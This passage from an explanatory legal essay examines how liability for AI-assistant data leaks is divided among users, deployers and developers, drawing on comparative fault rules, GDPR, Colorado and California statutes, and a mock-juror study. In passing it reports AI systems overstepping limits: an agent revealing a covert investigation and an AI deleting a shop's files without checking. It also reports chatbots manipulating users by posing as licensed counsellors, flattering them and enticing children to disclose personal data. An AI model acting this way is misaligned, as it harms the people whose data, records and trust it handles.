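American rules are more lenient toward small clinics. The health department does not require a covered entity to monitor its business associates. A clinic that has signed the right contract generally has to act only if it learns that the associate is breaking it. The clinic is also responsible for an associate that is legally its agent, but that depends largely on whether the clinic has the right to control how the associate does the work. A small clinic with a standard subscription has almost no such right,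 so its weak position, which the European guidelines disregard, partly protects it.

The best argument for making even a small clinic pay is that the patient trusted the clinic and has no practical way to find out which of its suppliers failed. The clinic knows its suppliers, holds the contracts, and may carry insurance. It could also have kept writing the letters by hand. Under the GDPR, it can recover the developer's share of the compensation afterwards, although an indemnity or a cap on damages in the developer's terms may limit or prevent this. This is a good reason to let the patient claim from the clinic first, but a much weaker one for leaving the whole loss there, because a clinic that had taken every precaution open to it would be paying for a fault that only the developer could have found.

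A clinic that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can't share the cost with the developer under the GDPR, but it or its IT contractor builds the store that holds the letters. The clinic still can't see why the model writes what it does, but it can keep each patient's entries separate.

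## The view that fault should be split by percentage

In case B, three parties could each have prevented the leak. The clerk could have left the patient's name out, the clinic could have switched the memory feature off, and the developer could have limited each search to the right person's entries. A rule that puts the whole loss on one of them excuses the other two. Supporters of sharing would instead have a judge or jury assign each party a percentage of the fault and make each pay that share of the loss.

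American courts already split fault by percentage in road accidents and other negligence cases. The patient would first need a state that allows negligence claims for purely financial losses, as Pennsylvania did for the hospital employees in *Dittman*.

### What the victim's own share does to the award

Under the older rule, called *contributory negligence*, a victim whose own carelessness contributed to the harm recovers nothing, however small the contribution. In *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), for example, an English court refused compensation to a man who had been riding too fast when he hit a pole that the defendant had left across the road. England abandoned the rule in 1945 and most American states have since done the same, but Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still largely follow it.

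Most other states use some form of *comparative fault*. The pure form reduces the award by the victim's share of the fault, so a victim who was 90% at fault still recovers 10% of the loss. Many states add a cut-off. Some use a *50% bar*, under which a victim with half the fault or more recovers nothing. Others set the bar at 51%, so a victim with exactly half the fault can still recover half the loss.

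The patient in case B did nothing wrong, but suppose the clinic had noticed the leak and written to the patient the same day, and the patient had left the letter unopened for two weeks while the news spread. A jury might then give the patient 10% of the fault, the clerk 30%, the clinic 20% and the developer 40%. Under comparative fault, with or without the bar, the patient would recover $9,000 of the $10,000 loss. Under contributory negligence the patient would get nothing, although the other three had 90% of the fault.

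In case A, a jury would divide the fault between the patient and the developer. If the patient typed in their name before the letter needed it, the jury might put the patient's share at 40%, and the patient would recover $6,000. If the patient had also ignored a notice that the company was repairing a fault in its memory feature, the jury might raise that share to 55%. The patient would then recover $4,500 under pure comparative fault and nothing under the 50% bar.

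| Victim's share of fault | Pure comparative fault | 50% bar | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (case B) | $9,000 | $9,000 | $0 |
| 40% (case A) | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| 55% (case A) | $4,500 | $0 | $0 |

### When one of the parties cannot pay

When one defendant can't pay, the liability rule determines who bears the loss. Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share of the $9,000 award. The clerk owes $3,000, the clinic $2,000 and the developer $4,000, so if the clerk can't pay, the patient collects $6,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the patient can collect the whole $9,000 from any one of them. If the developer pays it all, it has to recover the others' shares from them, and it bears the loss if the clerk can't pay.

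Some states spread the missing share among everyone else in proportion to their fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites several statutes and model rules that do this. Without the clerk, the patient has 10 points of fault, the clinic 20 and the developer 40, so they bear one, two and four sevenths of the clerk's $3,000. The patient loses another $429 and ends up with about $8,571.

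If the clerk is the clinic's employee, however, the clerk's poverty should make no difference. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, an employer that is liable for an employee's wrong must pay the employee's entire share, even in a state with several liability. The clinic would therefore owe $5,000, for its own 20% and the clerk's 30%. The patient is left with $6,000 only if the clinic isn't liable for the clerk, for example because the clerk is an independent contractor.

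Adding the two shares together can also make a defendant liable for the whole award, because some states impose joint and several liability only above a certain percentage of fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added them to get 64%, which put the employer over the state's 60% threshold and made it liable for the whole award. The clinic's combined 50% would fall short of that threshold and of the 51% that other states use.

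Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI and so helps cause a single harm. If fault is split by percentage, the victim can collect the user's share only from the user, who usually has less money than the companies, and may never receive it. Environmental law has precedents for joint and several liability. Nevada and Oregon generally limit each careless defendant's liability to its own share, but make exceptions for spills of hazardous substances.

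The drawback of joint liability is that a party with a small share of the fault may have to pay for everybody. If the developer went bankrupt, a four-doctor clinic that was 20% at fault could owe the full $9,000. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their proposal might slow down smaller companies. Joint liability is easier to justify for a large developer than for the clinic, but under several liability the patient, who was least at fault, bears the unpaid share.

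### Full compensation first, shares afterwards

EU data protection law also divides the loss, but it compensates the victim first. Under Article 82(4) and (5) of the GDPR, the patient can collect the full amount from either company, which then recovers the other's share.

The GDPR's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows a court to divide compensation among companies in the same proceedings, as long as the victim still receives the full amount.

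In case B the patient could claim the whole $10,000 from the clinic. The clerk would normally be outside the scheme because, according to Brandi (2025), Germany's highest civil court held in October 2025 that employees are generally not controllers. Counting the clerk's share, the clinic would have 50 points of fault and the developer 40. If the two companies divided the loss in those proportions, the clinic would bear about $5,556 and the developer $4,444. The GDPR sets no method for measuring each company's share, so a court could reach other figures.

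The same German court showed how this protects victims in a case about the music service Deezer. Deezer's contract with an outside supplier ended on 1 December 2019. The supplier had emailed the day before that it would delete the site and its data, but its staff moved the users' records to a test system instead. From November 2022, hackers offered the records for sale on the dark web. Zervos (2026), in *Failure to monitor processors*, notes that the contract required confirmation of deletion within 21 days, but Deezer didn't get it until February 2023.

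One user sued Deezer, and the court held it responsible despite the supplier's failure, because Deezer had not checked that the supplier had deleted the data. The user didn't have to prove how much of the fault was the supplier's. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) objects that the court should have examined the supplier's security, since the thieves did not get in because of the missing confirmation. That is a fair point about causation, but there would have been nothing to steal if Deezer had insisted on deletion.

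The GDPR has no rule that reduces compensation by the victim's percentage of fault. The nearest equivalent is a cut-off that the EU's highest court applied in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026). An Austrian man signed up for a German optician's newsletter, soon afterwards asked what data the company held on him, and demanded compensation when it refused. The company said he did this systematically for money. The Court held that a person whose own conduct was the determining cause of the damage has no right to compensation, for example if they handed over data purely to create a claim.

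The patient in case A handed over data to get a letter written, which is very different. A developer would struggle to show that typing a name was the determining cause of a leak through its own memory feature. National courts might still reduce the award under their own rules on a victim's fault, but *Brillen Rottler* doesn't settle whether they may. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg GDPR judgments from EU courts in 2025*, the controller's degree of fault doesn't affect the amount, so a slightly careless clinic owes the patient as much as a reckless one.

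### Colorado's law on developers and deployers

The US state of Colorado has passed a law that divides fault between AI companies. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and replaces a broader AI law that, according to Zweifel-Keegan, never took effect.

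The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care. If someone sues over unlawful discrimination in such a decision, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each was to blame. This rule creates no new joint and several liability, and it doesn't assign fault to the claimant where existing law would not.

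The developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer had intended, advertised, documented or agreed to. A deployer that uses a customer-service tool to reject job applicants would therefore be solely liable if the developer never offered the tool for that purpose. A contract can't make one company pay for the other's discrimination, though both may insure against liability for their own.

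None of this applies to the clinic's leak. The patient is not alleging discrimination, and the law also excludes tools that people use only to draft or organise material for human review, such as an assistant that writes insurance letters. The law might help the patient indirectly if the leaked diagnosis reached an employer whose hiring software then marked the patient down. It would divide the fault for the rejection between the employer and the maker of the hiring software, without including the assistant's developer.

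Still, a legislature could adapt the approach to leaks fairly easily. The intended-use test would work well in case B, because the clinic used the assistant for the kind of letter it was sold to write. The ban on shifting liability by contract would probably matter more to the clinic than the division of fault.

### How contracts change the shares

The developer and the deployer have usually signed a contract about who bears which losses, so what each company ends up paying often differs from the jury's percentages. Nguyen and colleagues therefore leave the division to contract law, and expect two corporations to be able to negotiate it. That expectation is more realistic for a hospital chain than for a small clinic that signs standard terms.

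The contract clauses that matter most are indemnities, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses if an outsider sues, and liability caps, which limit what one side can recover from the other. Neither binds the patient, who didn't sign the contract.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, give customers who build on its models an indemnity that includes claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer or its users knew or should have known about the infringement. A patient suing over a leaked diagnosis isn't making an infringement claim, so this promise wouldn't help the clinic.

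OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* makes OpenAI liable for what its subcontractors do with customers' data, but only within the limits on liability in the main agreement. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary, gives the limit as the fees the customer paid over the past twelve months, and adds that disputes go to arbitration rather than court.

Suppose the clinic pays $200 a month under terms like these, and the patient collects the whole $9,000 from it. The clinic's share, including the clerk's, is $5,000, and it would normally recover the other $4,000 from the developer. The cap limits that recovery to $2,400, so the clinic bears $6,600. If the contract also required the clinic to indemnify the developer against claims about anything its staff typed, the clinic might bear all $9,000, however much fault the jury assigned to the memory feature. A larger customer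 might negotiate a higher cap, or no cap, for leaks of personal data.

### Percentages that look more exact than they are

Juries can only roughly turn a judgement about carelessness into a percentage. No measurement shows that the clinic was 20% at fault rather than 25%. When Nguyen and colleagues asked mock jurors to divide fault, parties that a juror had described in identical terms received shares within ten percentage points of each other in only 37.3% of comparisons.

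How much this matters depends on the rule. Under pure comparative fault, an error of five points in the patient's share costs one side $500. Under the 50% bar, a patient in case A recovers $5,100 with 49% of the fault and nothing with 50%, so a difference that no jury can reliably detect decides the whole claim. This is a good reason to avoid cut-offs but a poor reason to return to all-or-nothing rules, which in effect round every party's share to zero or 100%.

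Under joint and several liability, the imprecision matters less to the victim. If the jury assigns the clinic 20% of the fault when 30% would have been fairer, the patient still receives $9,000, and the error affects only what the companies owe one another.

### Proving who caused the leak

Before anyone can assign percentages in case B, the patient has to show how the stranger came to see the diagnosis. The developer is probably at fault if the memory feature retrieved the wrong entry, the clinic if it had put two departments on one account, and the clerk if the clerk sent the letter to the wrong address. The best evidence is a record of the stranger's session that shows which stored entries the app added to the request and which account they came from.

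The developer usually holds that record, and it may no longer exist. Deleting logs quickly is good privacy practice because old logs can leak data, but it also destroys evidence. A developer could partly meet both concerns by recording which entries the app retrieved without keeping their contents. Colorado's new law requires developers and deployers of the software it covers to keep records such as version numbers and lists of changes for at least three years, although these would show which software was running and not what it retrieved.

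Someone who sues in an American court can demand documents from the developer. The clinic may have more trouble getting them if its contract requires arbitration, where the right to demand documents is often narrower. In Europe the patient can ask a controller what data it holds about them and who has received it. Under *Brillen Rottler*, a person can claim compensation for damage caused by a refusal to answer, which gives the clinic a reason to reply. The reply may still not reveal a fault in the memory feature that nobody has noticed.

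Missing evidence also distorts the shares. Some states let a jury assign fault to people who are not in the case, so a developer can blame an unidentified hacker or a bankrupt supplier that isn't there to respond. If the jury assigns that party 30% of the fault and each defendant owes only its own share, the patient loses $3,000. Joint and several liability largely protects the patient from this loss, as long as at least one careless defendant can pay.

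Splitting fault is also harder when the same information has leaked before. The email address of the man who sued Deezer had appeared in earlier breaches, and a Dresden appeal court thought his spam couldn't be traced to Deezer. Germany's highest civil court held that earlier leaks don't rule out a link between the new one and his fear of misuse, and that they affect only the amount of compensation. Clyde & Co criticises this because the claimant has to prove causation, and spam can rarely be traced to one breach. The criticism is stronger for spam than for a lost contract, since the patient's client can at least say how they heard about the diagnosis.

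### Losses too small for a trial

Dividing fault takes more work than assigning it all to one party, because each defendant has a reason to shift its share to the others. American claimants usually pay their own lawyers even if they win, so thirty hours of legal work at $300 an hour would use up a $9,000 award, before the cost of an expert to explain how the app searches its memory. Many people with a $10,000 loss would sensibly settle for much less, and the developer knows this.

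Claims for distress alone are smaller still. Clyde & Co points out that reductions for previous leaks could shrink even the €100 from the German court's Facebook case to a symbolic amount. The court has doubted whether awards under €10 would meet the EU's requirement that its rights be effective.

Victims can share the cost of a lawsuit by suing as a group, but comparative fault makes that harder. If a bug exposes the chats of 10,000 users, a court can decide in one trial whether the developer was careless, but each user's share of the fault depends on what that person typed and which warnings they saw. The court could decide the developer's fault for everyone first and then the individual shares, or it could ignore minor carelessness by users.

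In case B the patient can avoid much of the expense by suing only the clinic, under Article 82(4) or in a state with joint and several liability. The patient then has to prove the fault of one defendant instead of three. The clinic has to pursue the developer for the rest, and with a cap of $2,400 it may decide the claim isn't worth bringing.

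## The view that the assistant itself is to blame

The assistant asked for the diagnosis, kept it and showed it to a stranger, so some people would give it a share of the blame alongside the clerk, the clinic and the developer. A few legal scholars have gone further and considered whether the law should hold an assistant itself liable for harm.

### Why people see it as an agent

An assistant's developer trains a model, which then produces text that nobody at the company chose. In the trial by Staab and colleagues, the user of the agent that revealed a covert investigation only wanted a meeting scheduled, and the developer knew nothing about the employee. If no person decided to reveal the investigation, it seems natural to say that the agent did.

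Some mock jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues blamed the AI itself. One gave an AI system 12% of the fault for leaking a manuscript because it had some latitude, even though a company had deployed it. Another gave 65% to a system that had deleted business files without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. A third gave an AI only 20% for repeating confidential text because the company should have taught it not to.

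The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection takes the argument seriously in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of a bill on AI and liability. Committee staff accept that AI tools will at some point act in ways that their owners did not want and that no human design choice explains. They quote a legal scholar who points out that even a corporation's duties trace back to the people who created and run it, and that a truly autonomous AI would not fit this pattern.

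How well the argument fits a leak depends on how the data got out. An agent that decides for itself what to put in an email comes fairly close to the committee's description, but a memory feature that searches everyone's entries does not, because someone at the developer or the clinic built or configured it to work that way.

### Proposals for legal standing

A legal person is anyone or anything that can legally own property, owe duties, and sue or be sued. Companies are legal persons although they have no minds, so scholars who want to extend this status to AI don't need to show that an assistant is conscious. In a 1992 article, *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could act as a trustee, managing money for someone else. One objection was that it could not compensate anyone for its mistakes, and he suggested that insurance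 might solve this.

The idea reached mainstream politics in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons". The robots would then be responsible for repairing the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the next year, and the Commission never proposed such a status. By October 2020 the Parliament itself had decided that AI systems did not need legal personality.

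One advantage of the proposal is that, if the assistant were insured, the patient in case B could claim from its insurer without first working out whether the clerk, the clinic or the developer had been careless. But the developer or the clinic would presumably have to pay for the insurance, so the cost would still fall on a company. If the claims exceeded the cover, the victims would lose the rest while the companies behind the assistant were protected, much as shareholders are when a company goes bankrupt. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns that legal personality for AI could let those who profited from creating it avoid liability for the harm it does.

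Without insurance or a fund, blaming the assistant would leave the patient worse off than now. If a jury gave the assistant 20% of the fault and each party owed only its own share, the patient could not collect $2,000 of the $10,000. Maritime law lets people sue a ship, but that works because a court can sell the ship to pay them. The assistant has no property, and the software belongs to the developer.

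### The law's answer

Nguyen and colleagues explain that under current American tort law, an AI system cannot be a defendant, bear fault or compensate a victim. The position is the same in English law. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts on how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on AI harms. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that its main conclusion is that established principles can deal with harm caused by AI without a special regime. The statement does not bind judges, but so far they have little case law to follow instead.

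In California, a company can't defend itself by arguing that the assistant acted independently. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, became law on 13 October 2025 and, as the law firm Baker Botts notes, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In case B this rule would cover all three defendants, including the clerk.

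AB 316's ban does not create any new liability, and the patient would still have to prove carelessness or whatever else the claim requires. A final subdivision also lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of "any other person or entity", so the developer could still blame the clerk.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had told the Senate committee that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, including on those three points. The final text addresses that objection. TechNet also argued that the bill risked imposing strict liability. The Assembly committee replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability and removed only a theoretical defence, which did not seem to have been used in California and was unlikely to succeed there.

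The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully. Its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's chatbot case, though the tribunal there had inferred the argument from what the airline said.

Under AB 316, a developer can't defend itself by saying that the AI acted on its own, but it may be able to make nearly the same argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee said that the bill was meant to prevent defendants from using an AI's autonomy in this way, but the enacted text expressly lets defendants present evidence on foreseeability. Judges will have to distinguish the two arguments. The distinction should matter less for leaks than for more unusual accidents, because researchers have repeatedly measured how often assistants disclose what they shouldn't.

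### The comparison with an employee

Even if nobody can sue the assistant, the law could treat its mistakes like those of an employee. The clinic in case B would then take on the assistant's share of the fault, just as it takes on the clerk's.

Nguyen and colleagues give a policy reason for this approach. If a company had to pay for its employees' mistakes but not for those of an AI agent doing the same job, it could reduce its liability by replacing people with software. The comparison also gives courts a workable test. They can ask whether a human in the same job would have been careless to do what the assistant did, without deciding what the assistant "meant" to do.

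The comparison between an assistant and an employee doesn't fit existing law exactly. An employer is normally liable for a wrong that its employee committed, but an assistant that owes nobody a legal duty can't commit a legal wrong. A legislature could fix this by telling courts to judge the assistant as if it were a person.

It is also unclear who the employer would be. The clinic gives the assistant its daily work, but the developer trained it and can change how it behaves. When one business lends a worker to another, courts usually ask who controlled the work. That test would put the assistant's share of the blame on the clinic, even though the clinic can't inspect the model. Treating the assistant as a product would put that share on the developer instead.

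### The mock-juror experiment

In practice, the assistant is never listed as a party in a jury trial. Jurors who privately think it was at fault have to assign that blame elsewhere, and the verdict doesn't show where. Nguyen and colleagues designed their experiment, published in November 2026, to find out where the blame goes.

The researchers recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and registered their research plan before collecting data. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, giving 398 sets of answers. In every case somebody lost $100,000. In one, a manuscript leaked through an AI system. In the others, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a man with a kidney condition fasted on a friend's advice while following an AI-written diet, and an AI deleted a shop's records while fixing a neighbour's website.

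Participants first learned what counts as legal fault. A party had to have acted without reasonable care, the harm had to be unlikely without that act, and it had to be a foreseeable result. The experiment then had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the company, the user and the AI system.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.
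3. They learned the rules that turn fault into money and divided it once more, while a calculator showed what each defendant would owe.

The paper calls the company the "deployer", but in every case the company both built and ran the AI system, as the developer of a consumer assistant does.

The manuscript case is the closest to a leak of protected information. An author has a $100,000 book deal, and his publisher advises him to share drafts through links that don't allow downloads. He forgets, and emails his unpublished novel as an ordinary PDF to a few close friends. One of them, an editor, uploads it to an AI system and asks it to write his feedback. The company trains its system on users' uploads unless they opt out. Strangers later get the system to reproduce long passages, which they post online, and the publisher cancels the deal.

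The researchers wrote the facts to imply that the author was about 10% at fault and the company and the editor about 45% each. The author could have sent a safer link, but had no duty to monitor what his friends did with AI. The company and the editor each had a duty to prevent the leak and an easy way to do it. The company could have asked for consent before training, and the editor could have opted out or read the book himself. On average, participants' second answers came close to the intended split.

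Like the patient in case B, the author never used the AI system. But the story has no clinic, and the editor acted on his own initiative. The participants also knew from the scenario that the system had memorised the text, so they didn't have to decide how it had leaked. A real claimant would find the memorisation hard to prove.

### How often jurors blamed the AI

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both their cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI system some fault at least once. The system was given a share of the fault in 39.6% of the answers about the manuscript and 37.1% of those about the deleted records, but in only 15.6% for the kidnapping and 9.5% for the diet. In the last two cases, the facts did not show that the AI's output had caused the harm. Participants therefore seem to have blamed the system mainly for what it did, rather than simply because AI was involved.

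Participants also didn't seem to blame the assistant out of a belief that it had a mind. At the end of the study, they rated how far the AI systems they use every day can plan and control themselves, and how far these systems can feel pain and pleasure. Both ratings were at most weakly linked to the fault they had assigned, and two-thirds of participants gave the lowest possible score on both questions about feelings. This fits the argument that an assistant can be at fault without being conscious, as a company can.

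### Where the blame went

Nguyen and colleagues use the term *blame leakage* for jurors moving some of the blame they gave the AI in the first phase to the victim or the user in the second. This could happen in 97 sets of answers. Measuring it requires an assumption about where the AI's share should have gone, and they tried two.

Under the first standard, the company should take the AI's whole share, as an employer would. Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 sets (73%), going only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. Under the second standard, the shares of all three remaining parties should grow in proportion to the fault they already had. Many American courts and statutes handle the share of someone who can't pay this way. Blame then leaked in 26 of 95 sets (27%), excluding two sets that had given the AI 100% and so left no other fault to scale up.

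One participant's answers about the manuscript show the difference.

| | Author | Company | Editor | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all three grow in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

This juror had 15 points to reassign but also took 10 from the company. Under comparative fault, the increase in the author's share would cut the award for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000. If each defendant owed only its own share and the editor had no money, the author would collect $30,000, compared with $55,000 if the company had absorbed the AI's share. Two other participants gave the same first answer, but one moved all 15 points to the company and the other increased everybody's share almost exactly in proportion.

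The 73% figure needs care because it counts as leakage the answers of jurors who merely scaled everything up, and the researchers do not commit to the idea that a company should absorb all of its AI's fault. The 27% figure is better evidence that some people shift blame to the victim or the user when they can't blame the AI. But it covers only the answers in which participants had blamed the AI, which were about a quarter of all usable answers, so proportional leakage affected about 7% of the total.

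The experiment also had no comparison group that repeated the task with the AI still on the list. Some people would probably have changed their numbers on a second attempt anyway, and any change that went against the victim or the user would have counted as leakage.

### Whether the money changed verdicts

Some liability rules have cut-offs, such as denying any award to a victim who bears half the fault or more. A sympathetic juror who knew about the cut-off might lower the victim's share of the fault to avoid it. To test this, the researchers taught a third of the participants only rules without cut-offs and taught the rest one rule with a cut-off.

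Few answers crossed a cut-off after people learned of it, only 10 of 258 (3.9%) between the second and third phases. In the comparison group, which was not told about the cut-offs, 3 of 131 answers (2.3%) crossed them. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect alone. Together, they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the cut-off by 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 7.6 points.

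The few jurors who crossed the threshold did not mention money, and several gave new factual reasons. One juror in the manuscript case raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the whole award. This juror assumed that the company had led the editor to believe the data would be safe, which the scenario didn't say. Another juror, in the deleted records case, lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and called this a small adjustment.

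The test was weaker for some rules than for others, because jurors were likely to cross a rule's fault threshold only if their first answer was near it. Under contributory negligence, which denies any award to a victim with even 1% of the fault, only 23% of the relevant answers initially gave the victim between 1% and 20%, the range in which the researchers thought a change likely. So it's safer to say that the rules rarely changed these verdicts than that jurors generally ignore the consequences.

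### The proposal and its limits

Based on these two results, Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability, which would protect the victim when some of the blame shifts to a user who can't pay. Because learning about the rules changed so few verdicts, they think juries would be unlikely to invent fault for an innocent company just to give the victim someone rich to sue.

The proposal doesn't help a victim who absorbs the blame, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Joint liability doesn't restore what a court deducts for the victim's own fault, and in 23 of the 97 sets the blame had shifted to the victim alone. A more direct remedy would be to put the assistant on the verdict form and add its share to the company's, as courts do with an employee's. In the example above, the author would then be 10% at fault and the company 55%. The court would still need a rule for dividing the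 assistant's share when one company built the assistant and another deployed it, as in case B.

The experiment can't answer that last question, because its cases merged the two companies. It also differs from a trial. The participants were volunteers on a website, all required to have at least a bachelor's degree, which many American jurors don't have. The researchers also excluded nine people who appeared to have used AI to take part. Everyone read a paragraph of settled facts and answered alone, without hearing witnesses or lawyers. Real jurors deliberate, and one who wanted to take a quarter of the award from the author would have to persuade the others. Deliberation might reduce blame leakage, though it could also spread it if the first person to speak blamed the victim.

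### Whom users blame

Users also disagree about the assistant's responsibility when they judge a conversation rather than a lawsuit. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people, most of them young, about manipulative chatbots. Each person compared a manipulative answer with a neutral one in 11 scenarios and said who was responsible.

The answers varied with the kind of manipulation. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 people blamed the company, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. When a chatbot gave academic references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six people blamed the user for being taken in by excessive flattery. This makes some sense, because a false licence number looks like somebody's decision and invented references look like a malfunction.

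The researchers argue that, whatever users think, responsibility should rest with human organisations. The interview plan named the model as a possible answer, which may have prompted people to choose it, so the figures need some caution. One participant thought that a company's disclaimer put it in a "grey area". If other users agree, a warning that chatbots make mistakes may protect a company from users' blame even where it would not protect it in court.

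People who confide in a chatbot about their mental health seem to put the burden of protecting their data mostly on themselves. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK with conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. Several described holding back identifying details, and one said that "you've got to be careful what you tell ChatGPT". Another refused to take personal responsibility, but only because they trusted the secure methods they had read about. None of the participants was assigning blame after a leak, so their answers describe how people try to avoid harm more than whom they would blame for it.

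Some of the same people called the chatbot a friend, and one said it would never cheat them. Seeing the assistant as an agent can make people trust it with more, as well as blame it when things go wrong. Purohit and Heuer found that participants said little about privacy, even though some had told a chatbot things they kept from their therapists. Purohit and Heuer think companies should provide safeguards rather than leave the burden on people who need support. All the participants had been in therapy, and people without that experience might be less careful about what they disclose.

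## Whether the assistant asked for the data

The people Purohit and Heuer interviewed mostly decided for themselves how much to tell a chatbot, but an assistant can influence that decision by asking. If the patient in case A volunteers a diagnosis the letter doesn't need, the developer can fairly say that the patient chose to reveal it. If the app asked for the diagnosis, the patient was only answering a question, and people tend to assume that whoever asks needs the answer and will protect it.

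Whether the assistant asked for the data mainly affects how much of the loss the user should bear. A jury that put 40% of the fault on a patient who volunteered a name might put only 10% on one who typed it at the app's request, which would raise the award from $6,000 to $9,000. Asking doesn't settle who caused the leak, because a faulty memory feature will show a stranger the diagnosis whether or not the patient volunteered it.

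An unnecessary question can also help to cause the loss, because the assistant would not otherwise have held the extra details that leaked.

### Children's data in the United States

American law on children's privacy comes close to making the request the test. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), an online business generally needs a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13, if its service is directed to children or it knows it is dealing with a child. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* (eCFR, 2013) defines collecting as gathering information by any means, and its first example is "requesting, prompting, or encouraging a child to submit personal information online".

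"Encouraging" covers more than direct questions. A chatbot that tells a ten-year-old it would love to hear about their family has encouraged the child to talk, even though it hasn't requested any particular fact. The developer can't defend itself by saying that the child chose to reply, because the rule leaves that choice to the parent. Even a child's remark about a parent's illness counts as personal information once the company links it to an identifier such as the child's user number. A service also may not require more information for a game or other activity than the activity reasonably needs.

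The rule doesn't require the assistant to have asked for the data, though. Children usually speak first to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, but Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's voice recordings for years and undermined parents' requests to delete them.

### Chatbots that children confided in

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they run companion chatbots. The commissioners approved the orders 3–0 (DLA Piper, 2025). The law firm Davis+Gilbert mentions the concern that companions may entice children into sharing sensitive information. eWeek's *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure* reports that the FTC asked whether the companies collect or share personal information from children's conversations. The inquiry is a study, not an enforcement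 action.

Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) describes a complaint dated 8 January 2026, in which the state alleges that Character Technologies collected children's data without parental consent. The state also alleges that the service included chatbots modelled on characters from Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street. That could help it show that the service was directed to children, because the FTC considers animated characters when it decides that question. Some chatbots allegedly called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors. A child who believed this would expect to talk about symptoms, so the label could prompt the child to share them much as a question would.

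Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its users' chat histories went up for sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, and reports that an investigation by several states had identified potential privacy violations. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the sale covers more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C. oppose the sale. They say the proposed terms would not require the buyer to delete a user's data on request, while the company says its privacy policy still protects users.

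The attorneys general would have the same objection to the sale even if the children had volunteered everything. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy's regulator fined the companion app Replika €5 million, partly for poor age checks. The authorities in these actions have relied mainly on age, consent and what companies did with the chats, all of which are easier to prove than the effect of a chatbot's manner.

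### Solicited and unsolicited information

Australia has separate rules for information that an organisation asks for and information that simply arrives. Principle 3 of its Privacy Act covers *solicited data*, which an organisation has requested or taken some other active step to get. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, explains the principle in *Chapter 3 APP 3 collection of solicited personal information*. An organisation may solicit only what it reasonably needs for its work, not information that is merely "helpful, desirable or convenient". It must use fair means and usually needs consent for health information.

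In April 2026 the Privacy Commissioner applied this test to a rental platform and found that the platform did not need to ask applicants for their gender or visa expiry date. A tribunal is reviewing the decision.

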